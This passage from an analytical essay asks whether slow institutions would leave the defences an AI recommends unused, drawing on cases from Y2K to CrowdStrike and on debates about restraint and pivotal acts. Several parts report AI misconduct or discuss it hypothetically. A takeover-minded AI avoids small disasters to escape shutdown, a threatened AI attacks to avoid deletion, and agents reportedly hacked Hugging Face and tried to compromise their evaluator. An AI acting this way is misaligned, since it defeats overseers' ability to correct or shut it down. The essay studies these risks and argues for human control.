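The rest went fast. On February 24, the day of the invasion, the Ukrainian ambassador in London and an Amazon executive listed the most important records with pen and paper, starting with the population register and land ownership. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* says that its portable storage devices were in Ukraine within three days. By the fourth month of the war, the company had moved more than 10 million gigabytes of data from 42 government bodies and many other institutions. PrivatBank,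 which serves about 40% of the population, moved 270 applications from 3,500 servers in under 45 days.

These figures come from the supplier, and without a total for the state's data, nobody can work out what share of it was saved. Amazon dealt with most of the usual obstacles itself. Its help for Ukraine, including this work, had cost it about $75 million by December 2022, and it already had the devices, the data centres and years of contact with Ukrainian officials.

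### Which conditions an AI could supply

| Case | Threat or date | Who had to act | Money in advance | Solution at the start | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Fixed date | Nearly every organisation | For federal agencies, from late 1998 | Known but laborious | High |
| DNS | Flaw shown to vendors | About 150 vendors, then every operator | Little needed | Ready | Low |
| CFCs | Ozone hole | Governments and a few producers | Only later, for poorer countries | Partly ready | Moderate |
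| Vaccines | Rising deaths | One government and six companies | About $13 billion | Promising but untested | Low for companies |
| Ukraine | Troops on the border, then war | One parliament and dozens of institutions | Amazon paid | Ready | Low |

Every case had a fixed date or a danger that the people in charge could see or check. The Y2K repairs were fast despite high costs and many decision-makers, probably because an organisation that ignored the date would have broken its own computers. A water plant may never suffer for ignoring a software patch, so it has less reason to act quickly.

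An AI is best at supplying the technical solution. It could also make compliance cheaper, for example by finding a way to protect old controllers without replacing them. It can recommend measures that depend on fewer people, such as an automatic updater from the vendor, though it can't reduce the number of water plants. A company that sells AI could pay for much of the work, as Amazon did, but a legislature would have to vote to fund anything on the scale of Warp Speed.

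It is much harder to show institutions a visible threat, unless the threat is a software flaw that the AI can demonstrate, as Kaminsky did. A forecast date for a catastrophic AI would be much less convincing than January 1, 2000, which nobody could dispute. Even with Russian troops on the border and foreign governments giving warnings for months, Ukraine's parliament changed the law only a week before the invasion.

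The preparations that helped in these cases didn't require anyone to believe that a disaster was certain. Governments could similarly agree now on how they would negotiate a limit on AI training, without setting the limit yet. The Vienna Convention was about as modest, and it may have saved a year or more.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Some people expect governments to act once an AI causes a disaster that frightens everyone but is small enough to survive. The best precedent is the ozone hole, whose discovery broke a deadlock that had lasted through ten years of scientific argument.

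Twenty-eight months is quick for a treaty, but it is several times longer than closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking. A warning disaster helps only if institutions have enough time to respond before the real one, and NotPetya came only 46 days after WannaCry.

An early warning is also less likely if the dangerous AI is competent, because an AI that planned to take control would have good reason to avoid a small disaster that might get it shut down. The warning would more likely come from a weaker or clumsier system, and people could then argue about whether it was evidence about stronger ones. They might blame the company, the user or the country involved, and pass a law that addresses the wrong problem.

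Even a huge disaster may not lead to lasting preparation. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and the following March it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress provided neither, though even the larger sum was less than 1% of Shulman's estimate of the damage. In August 2025 the health department cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the same technology that had allowed Moderna to design its vaccine in two days.

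South Korea did better after a much smaller outbreak. In 2015 MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then created an emergency authorisation process for new diagnostic tests and used it to approve a COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case. So a small disaster can lead to useful reform, but South Korea had nearly five years between the two outbreaks. The demonstrations that Christiano hopes for could give governments an earlier start without any victims, though they would be less frightening.

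### When speed does the damage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. The failure halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that had already crashed couldn't download the fix, so staff generally had to repair them by hand, one at a time, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* describes.

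CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once because it was meant to help computers recognise new attacks quickly. Many customers had chosen to receive new versions of the program only after others had tried them, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of file. If the company had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

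This argument supports a short delay much more strongly than a long one. The vendor of the water plants' software could send its patch to 100 plants, wait a day, send it to 1,000, and wait another day before sending it to the rest. That would take two days out of a window that lasts months. Attackers could study the patch in the meantime, so a vendor might reasonably skip the second day if somebody was already exploiting the flaw. It should still wait the first day, because a faulty patch that stopped 10,000 sets of pumps would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

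Governments can rush too. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine flu that experts thought might resemble the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. On March 24 President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress soon provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began 191 days after Ford's announcement, on October 1, and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks.

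The pandemic never came. On December 16 officials suspended the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. The director of the CDC lost his job early the next year.

Preparing for a pandemic was a reasonable gamble. The 1918 flu killed about 0.65% of Americans, which would have been about 1.4 million people in 1976, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a repeat meant 1,400 expected deaths. The mistake was to treat making the vaccine and using it as one decision. By October the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and officials could have stored the doses until it appeared elsewhere, as some scientists urged. Waiting would have delayed protection by a few weeks if a pandemic had started, but none did, and those 450 or so people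 would have been spared.

Vaintrob fears that in a crisis officials might rush to connect an AI to every important system. They would then be repeating the same mistake with something harder to withdraw than a vaccine. They could instead start preparing as soon as the AI gives its warning, and agree in advance what further evidence would make them connect it.

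## Whether slow adoption decides the outcome

Even a government that prepared well would depend on thousands of utilities to protect the water plants. If the AI delivered its list today and the past gap held, criminals would have open-weight models with similar hacking skills in four to seven months. In 2025, organisations that pay for scanners still had a fifth of their cases open three months after CISA listed a flaw, and an attacker who can pick any plant needs only one that is still vulnerable. Much of the delay comes from comment periods, budget cycles and scheduled shutdowns, which a more capable AI could do little to shorten. Even if all of the AI's advice were correct, much of it would be carried out too late to protect the plants.

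This is the strongest argument that slow adoption decides the outcome, and it is probably correct for attacks on scattered, ageing equipment. But a criminal who poisoned a city's water would not bring down civilisation. For larger dangers, slow adoption decides the outcome only if faster adoption would have changed it. Faster adoption by utilities would make no difference if no defence on the list could stop the dangerous AI, or if something else would have stopped it anyway.

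### When nobody acts decisively

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd describes a disaster that begins after developers solve alignment. He expects the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, able to do roughly any intellectual task) to follow their owners' orders, because the people in charge like power and obedience looks easier to build than good values. Unless progress is very sudden, the first AGI's owner will have no exotic way to destroy every rival's chips. The owner would have to sabotage rivals' software and then monitor everyone. That could fail or start a nuclear war, so the owner may well hold back.

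More and more groups then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order its AGI to hide, secretly build factories, make itself smarter and attack when ready. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. The first to attack probably wins, and decent owners are likely to wait longer than ruthless ones.

A commenter objected that Herd's position was inconsistent, because if the first attacker can win and suppress everyone else, then a pivotal act was feasible all along. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would suffice for both, but said he was worried about who would use them, since the worst owner wouldn't share a cautious owner's reluctance to carry out an act that might kill millions.

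Herd's argument is only partly about slow institutions. In his story, patching every water plant would not save anyone, because an AGI with time to improve in secret would look for a way around any defences. The outcome there depends on how quickly governments limit the number of people who control such an AI. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a few governments controlling a handful of AGIs, much as it has survived nine nuclear powers. After discussing the post with readers, he came to hope that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a moratorium on developing more, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' support.

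### Friction on the attacker's side

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks scenarios like AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, give advanced technology to only one side. In its darker version, a superhuman AI covers the prairies with factories and then, in 2030, kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin points out that people in the same scenario can cure cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

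He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut spread 18-fold, enough to stop measles. But an 18-fold reduction would require everyone to adopt all three. If each measure reached a random half of the population, the reductions would shrink to about 1.6-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold, or 2.9-fold combined. That would nearly stop a virus whose carriers each infect three others, as the original COVID-19 strain did. Someone with measles, who would otherwise infect about 15 people, would still infect about five. Stopping measles would take about 97% adoption of all three measures.

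Buterin's argument doesn't require a complete defence. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it, and defenders would then need less coverage. This argument is good for a patient AI but weaker for one that expects its developer to replace it next month. Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that such an AI might prefer a poor chance of winning to certain deletion.

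In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks and benefits come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, and that organisations deploy it very slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They found that organisations making predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime, mostly still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. This caution is often justified. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one sign it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

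If they are right, slow adoption limits the danger as well as delaying the defence. A utility that takes three years to approve an AI adviser won't let an untested AI control its pumps in the meantime. Physical attacks also take time and effort, since somebody has to obtain materials, build equipment and avoid being noticed.

A software attack avoids nearly all of this because it doesn't need its victims' permission. An AI run by someone else can break into the utility's controllers even if the utility has refused to buy any AI. AI agents can also do harm before any customer adopts them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the swarm Amodei described in September 2026 consisted of OpenAI's agents, which hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system evaluating them.

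Human criminals are slowed too, because they have to learn new tools and find ways to make money from break-ins. That may be one reason attackers had exploited so few AI-found flaws by mid-2026. But the danger starts as soon as one attacker adopts a capable AI, and defending against an attacker who can choose any target requires nearly every defender to adopt it.

The law adds to the imbalance. Barten and Martin note that an aligned AI's owners are answerable in court, so it has to stay within the law, while a hostile AI can steal money, hijack servers and blackmail people. In their account, a defensive AI run by a security company could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. One run by the police could act only in its own country and only after somebody had broken a law. An army's AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. The defenders also have advantages,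 such as legitimate money, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin do not conclude which side would win overall, but they warn that success in one domain could be enough for an attacker.

Buterin argues that attackers will eventually run out of flaws in the software that keeps people alive, because everyone will have AIs that find bugs or prove code correct, and developers will use them before release. This may well be true of software written in 2035, but water plants run code from 2010, and their owners have to protect it in the meantime. The defence he proposes also requires that local authorities keep control of their own physical security, that the hostile AI be unable to disable all of their systems at once, and that it not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist. Two of these three conditions depend largely on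 how well institutions secure their computers and choose their suppliers.

### When a few companies are enough

Buterin also thinks that defenders may need to reach far fewer people than it seems. Giving everyone an AI that protects them from manipulation would take too long, but if the important decisions all fall within a few years, it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them. Many of these people already consult several AIs.

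Much of the world's technology passes through a few hands in a similar way. Some of the largest dangers therefore have a short list of companies that could reduce them without waiting for anyone else:

| Danger | Who could act | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in phones, browsers and office computers | A few platform owners, through automatic updates | Machines that no longer receive updates |
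| A rogue AI that rents computers to run copies of itself | Large cloud providers | Hijacked computers and private data centres |
| Theft of a dangerous model | The developer that holds it | Models that someone has already published or stolen |
| A reckless group training its own dangerous model | Chip designers and manufacturers | Chips already sold, and methods that need fewer of them |
| Someone ordering the DNA of a pathogen | Gene-synthesis companies | Companies that don't check orders, and labs with their own machines |
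| Break-ins at water plants | Vendors, for equipment they can update remotely | Old controllers |

Chips are the most promising case. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends that governments use this sort of control to keep malicious groups away from large computing clusters. It also recommends strong security around the most powerful models and limits on publishing them. These measures work much better before a model is leaked or released.

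Gene synthesis shows why adoption by a few companies may not be enough. Members of the industry's main screening group check both customers and sequences, and the group estimates that they account for roughly 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But a careful terrorist would order from a company outside the group.

So the reply works best against dangers that have to pass through a bottleneck, such as large training runs and attacks on up-to-date consumer devices. It does little to protect old equipment with many owners, and it can't undo the release of a model. It also assumes the companies will act. A chip maker that turns away customers loses sales to a rival that doesn't, so a government may still have to order all chip makers to refuse the same customers.

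Relying on a few companies also means that a hostile AI that got control of one vendor's update system could reach every machine the vendor protects. Buterin worries that a dominant AI could turn any central defence against the people it was meant to protect, so he prefers to make society less vulnerable in many places at once, with open tools under local control. His approach is safer against an AI that has already infiltrated the central systems, but it brings back the thousands of separate decisions that made adoption slow. For the next few months, the central approach seems better for ordinary flaws, because Microsoft can protect a clinic long before the clinic can learn to protect itself. The central approach is much harder to recommend for anything that can't be reversed.

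### Outgrowing every rival

A more ambitious reply is that institutions wouldn't have to be quick, because the aligned AI would become so strong that later rivals hardly mattered. The clearest version appears in a discussion under Otto Barten's *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023). Barten argued that aligning one AI doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Since no leading laboratory planned a pivotal act, he concluded that lasting regulation was the best hope.

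A commenter disagreed with the premise, arguing that an AI people can trust to do research and run industry could reach the limits of technology first, then build an enormous industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A hostile AI that appeared later might catch up in knowledge but would have far fewer factories and machines. The wealthier side could stop engineered diseases with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation. It could find any software flaw that a poorer attacker could find, and send millions of interceptors against each nuclear missile. If physics allowed a weapon that let a tiny group destroy everything, the larger civilisation would probably discover it first and could enforce a ban. On this view, people think they need a pivotal act only because they doubt anyone will soon have an AI trustworthy enough to grow like this.

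One participant answered that an aligned AI can't build an industrial base in space until people are ready to let it, because it is aligned to them. Watching something more powerful than themselves expand would frighten most people, whatever its makers said about its values, and they would want to rein it in. An AI that respected them would have to take that seriously. Even if the experts agreed that expansion was necessary, any remotely democratic plan would have to include persuading the public and its leaders, which would take a long time. The participant also doubted that an AI able to take over the world would necessarily be able to build industry on that scale.

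The commenter replied that leaders might not be able to wait. Growth that fast could let one country disarm its rivals safely, which would upset the nuclear balance, and developers would be able to demonstrate this. Governments would then have to either trust their rivals to hold back, with some means of checking, or expand as fast as possible, and either choice would look scary and abrupt.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on how fast industry would grow. Suppose a rival starts some months after the leader, from the same size, and both double at the same steady rate. The ratio of the leader's resources to the rival's is then 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a six-month lead and industry that doubles every year, the leader has only about 1.4 times as much as its rival. If industry doubles every month, it has 64 times as much. But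 if the public takes five of those six months to agree to the expansion, the leader has only twice as much. Slow persuasion therefore does the most harm when industry grows fast, which is also when the plan would otherwise work.

Even 64 times the resources may not be enough if some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. A commenter under *six thoughts on ai safety* argued that anyone who relies on aligned AIs for protection has to show that those AIs could defend against every dangerous technology. This standard is fair if a single failure would kill everyone, though it is a high one that nobody applies to armies. Neither side of the exchange under Barten's post offers evidence that would meet it.

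### Asking for time first

If dangerous AI will arrive too soon for the rest of the list to be carried out, the AI's first recommendation could be to restrain AI development to gain time. An extra month would help every measure on the list, while a faster rollout of one patch helps only that patch. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AIs reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Utilities could use the same time to replace their controllers.

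Restraint would need some of the same institutions as the other measures, but far fewer of them. A limit on American companies would require Congress, the president, one capable agency and the compliance of a handful of developers. An international limit would require at least the United States and China, and probably the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Neither limit would depend on action by 10,000 utilities. But passing laws and agreeing on treaties are among the slowest steps, and a limit that leaves out one capable developer may fail completely.

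Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thinks current policy is at least a year behind the technology, though he accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons. He proposes requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to outside testing and letting the government block the release of unsafe ones, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

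Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, discusses the politics of slowing down in a later essay on restraint. A single company can slow down on its own, either by using up its lead over the others or by dropping out of the race and publishing safety research instead. But the first works only until competitors catch up, and the second doesn't remove the danger from companies still racing. He has more hope for national regulation, which could bind all the companies in one country, but is still fairly pessimistic about it. Restraint between countries seems even harder to him, though he thinks calling it a prisoner's dilemma exaggerates the difficulty.

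He gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence alone, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival builds it alone, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Suppose we add values to his example, with a world led by your country worth 1, a world led by the rival worth v, a shared world worth (1+v)/2, halfway between those two, and extinction worth 0. If the rival holds back, racing gives you 0.5 on average and holding back gives you 0.9 × (1+v)/2. Holding back is then better whenever v is above about 0.11, so even a country that strongly dislikes its rival should cooperate. But if the rival races, you do better by racing too. In game theory this is called a stag hunt, in which both sides would gain by cooperating and neither would want to defect alone, but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

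These results depend on both governments believing the risk is large. Suppose instead that a leader puts the risk at 2% with racing and 1% with restraint. Holding back is then worthwhile only if v is above about 0.98, which means the leader hardly cares which country leads the world. An AI's advice could make a difference here, because a leader who came to accept Carlsmith's figures would have a selfish reason to cooperate. But officials have good reasons to doubt a forecast they can't test. Carlsmith regards political will as the main bottleneck, and expects AI labour to help less with restraint than with technical research, since restraint depends so much on human interests and decisions.

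He takes some hope from the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. That shows how much governments can do once they are convinced, but convincing them can take a long time. The United States joined the war 27 months after it began, after Japan had attacked its fleet.

Delay of this kind also does harm, because people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and other catastrophes remain possible. Carlsmith puts the yearly background risk at about 0.75% for an individual and 0.1% for humanity. By his rough estimate, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for at least a few years if everyone really stopped. He worries more about the political effects of enforcement,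 because an international body strong enough to stop dangerous projects everywhere would also have a great deal of power over everything else.

Restraint and defence can also proceed together. Governments can start negotiating a limit on AI development while vendors patch their software, and the companies with the best models can slow development while sharing their current models with defenders. A limit that takes three years to agree will come too late for this year's software flaws, but it could still be in time for later, more dangerous models.

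### Acting without consent

The best case for bypassing a slow institution, such as a ministry that spends three years on a reporting rule, is that delay usually isn't refusal. Few of the 10,000 utilities would refuse protection against poisoning, and most of the late ones just haven't installed the patch yet. If waiting for them meant that everyone died, that would include the people whose consent the process was meant to protect.

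People have tried patching computers without their owners' permission on a small scale. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, which many overworked administrators hadn't done. But its traffic clogged networks, and the following month it interrupted the US State Department's visa checks for several hours. An AI could write a much more careful version for the water plants, but it still couldn't know that one plant's operators were relying on a controller that restarts badly, because it wouldn't have asked them.

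In April 2021, after hackers had left backdoors in Exchange email servers, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the backdoors from hundreds of American servers without first asking the owners. It didn't patch the servers or look for other intrusions, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards. The operation was quick because one judge's decision replaced hundreds of separate decisions by owners, but it was also narrow, public and open to challenge. It looks like a better model for an emergency than Welchia, at least in countries with independent courts.

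Critch's objections to acting alone concern a far larger operation, in which an AI developer would forcibly shut down every other AI project. He argues that intending to do this causes harm long before anyone acts. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Outsiders stop cooperating with it, and as it grows, its own staff stop trusting one another. Once the laboratory has a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it before somebody intervenes. Rivals who hear of the plan may fear for their physical safety and race harder.

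His own "AI immune system" includes emitters for disabling hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to use them. A developer could instead show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and they could help to regulate it.

One reader answered that the world still hasn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly, even though governments have known for years how dangerous it is. Its risks are easier to understand than AI's and less profitable to take. The same reader thought one actor would be so much more likely to succeed than all the major governments together that the difference would outweigh every drawback Critch lists. Another asked what the laboratory would do the next day, since governments would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. It would then have to defeat their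 armies or become a government itself.

That last question is the hardest for advocates of force. Destroying chips might take a day, but keeping them from being rebuilt would take years of either rule or cooperation. A laboratory that wanted cooperation would have to ask for it from governments it had just attacked. The reader's point about gain-of-function research is a sound reason to doubt that demonstrations are enough, but it doesn't show that force would work.

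An aligned AI wouldn't do any of this on its own initiative. The danger is that its overseers order it to, or that people hand over so many decisions that they no longer really oversee it. On November 25, 2026, Axios reported a dispute among AI leaders over the second possibility. It reported that many people at Anthropic were said to favour leaving some of humanity's decisions to superintelligent AI, and that leaders of rival companies were speaking out against the idea. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the idea was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them welcome the prospect.

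The best argument for ceding decisions to AI is that human institutions are slow. If an attack unfolds in minutes, a committee that meets weekly can't respond in time, and a trusted AI that decided well would save lives. Amodei made a similar point in February 2026, saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

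The best argument against giving AI the power to govern is that people may be unable to take it back. An AI that governs well this year may be wrong about something next year, or its makers may have been wrong about its values. Elections exist partly to correct mistakes like these. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future.

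Amodei rejected the idea just as firmly. In the statement printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He argued that society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, or even for security. He treated letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question on which he has mixed views. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do.

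This distinction allows faster action than it might seem to. A town could let an AI cut off a hijacked pump controller within seconds, under rules its council had approved and could withdraw, and the council would still be governing. It would no longer be governing if the AI could also decide which towns must shut their pumps, how much they must spend and when the emergency was over. This limit will be hard to maintain, because each extra task looks reasonable on its own and officials lose the ability to do work they no longer practise. Councils would therefore have to decide in advance which actions the AI may take alone and how staff can overrule it, and check regularly that staff are still able to.
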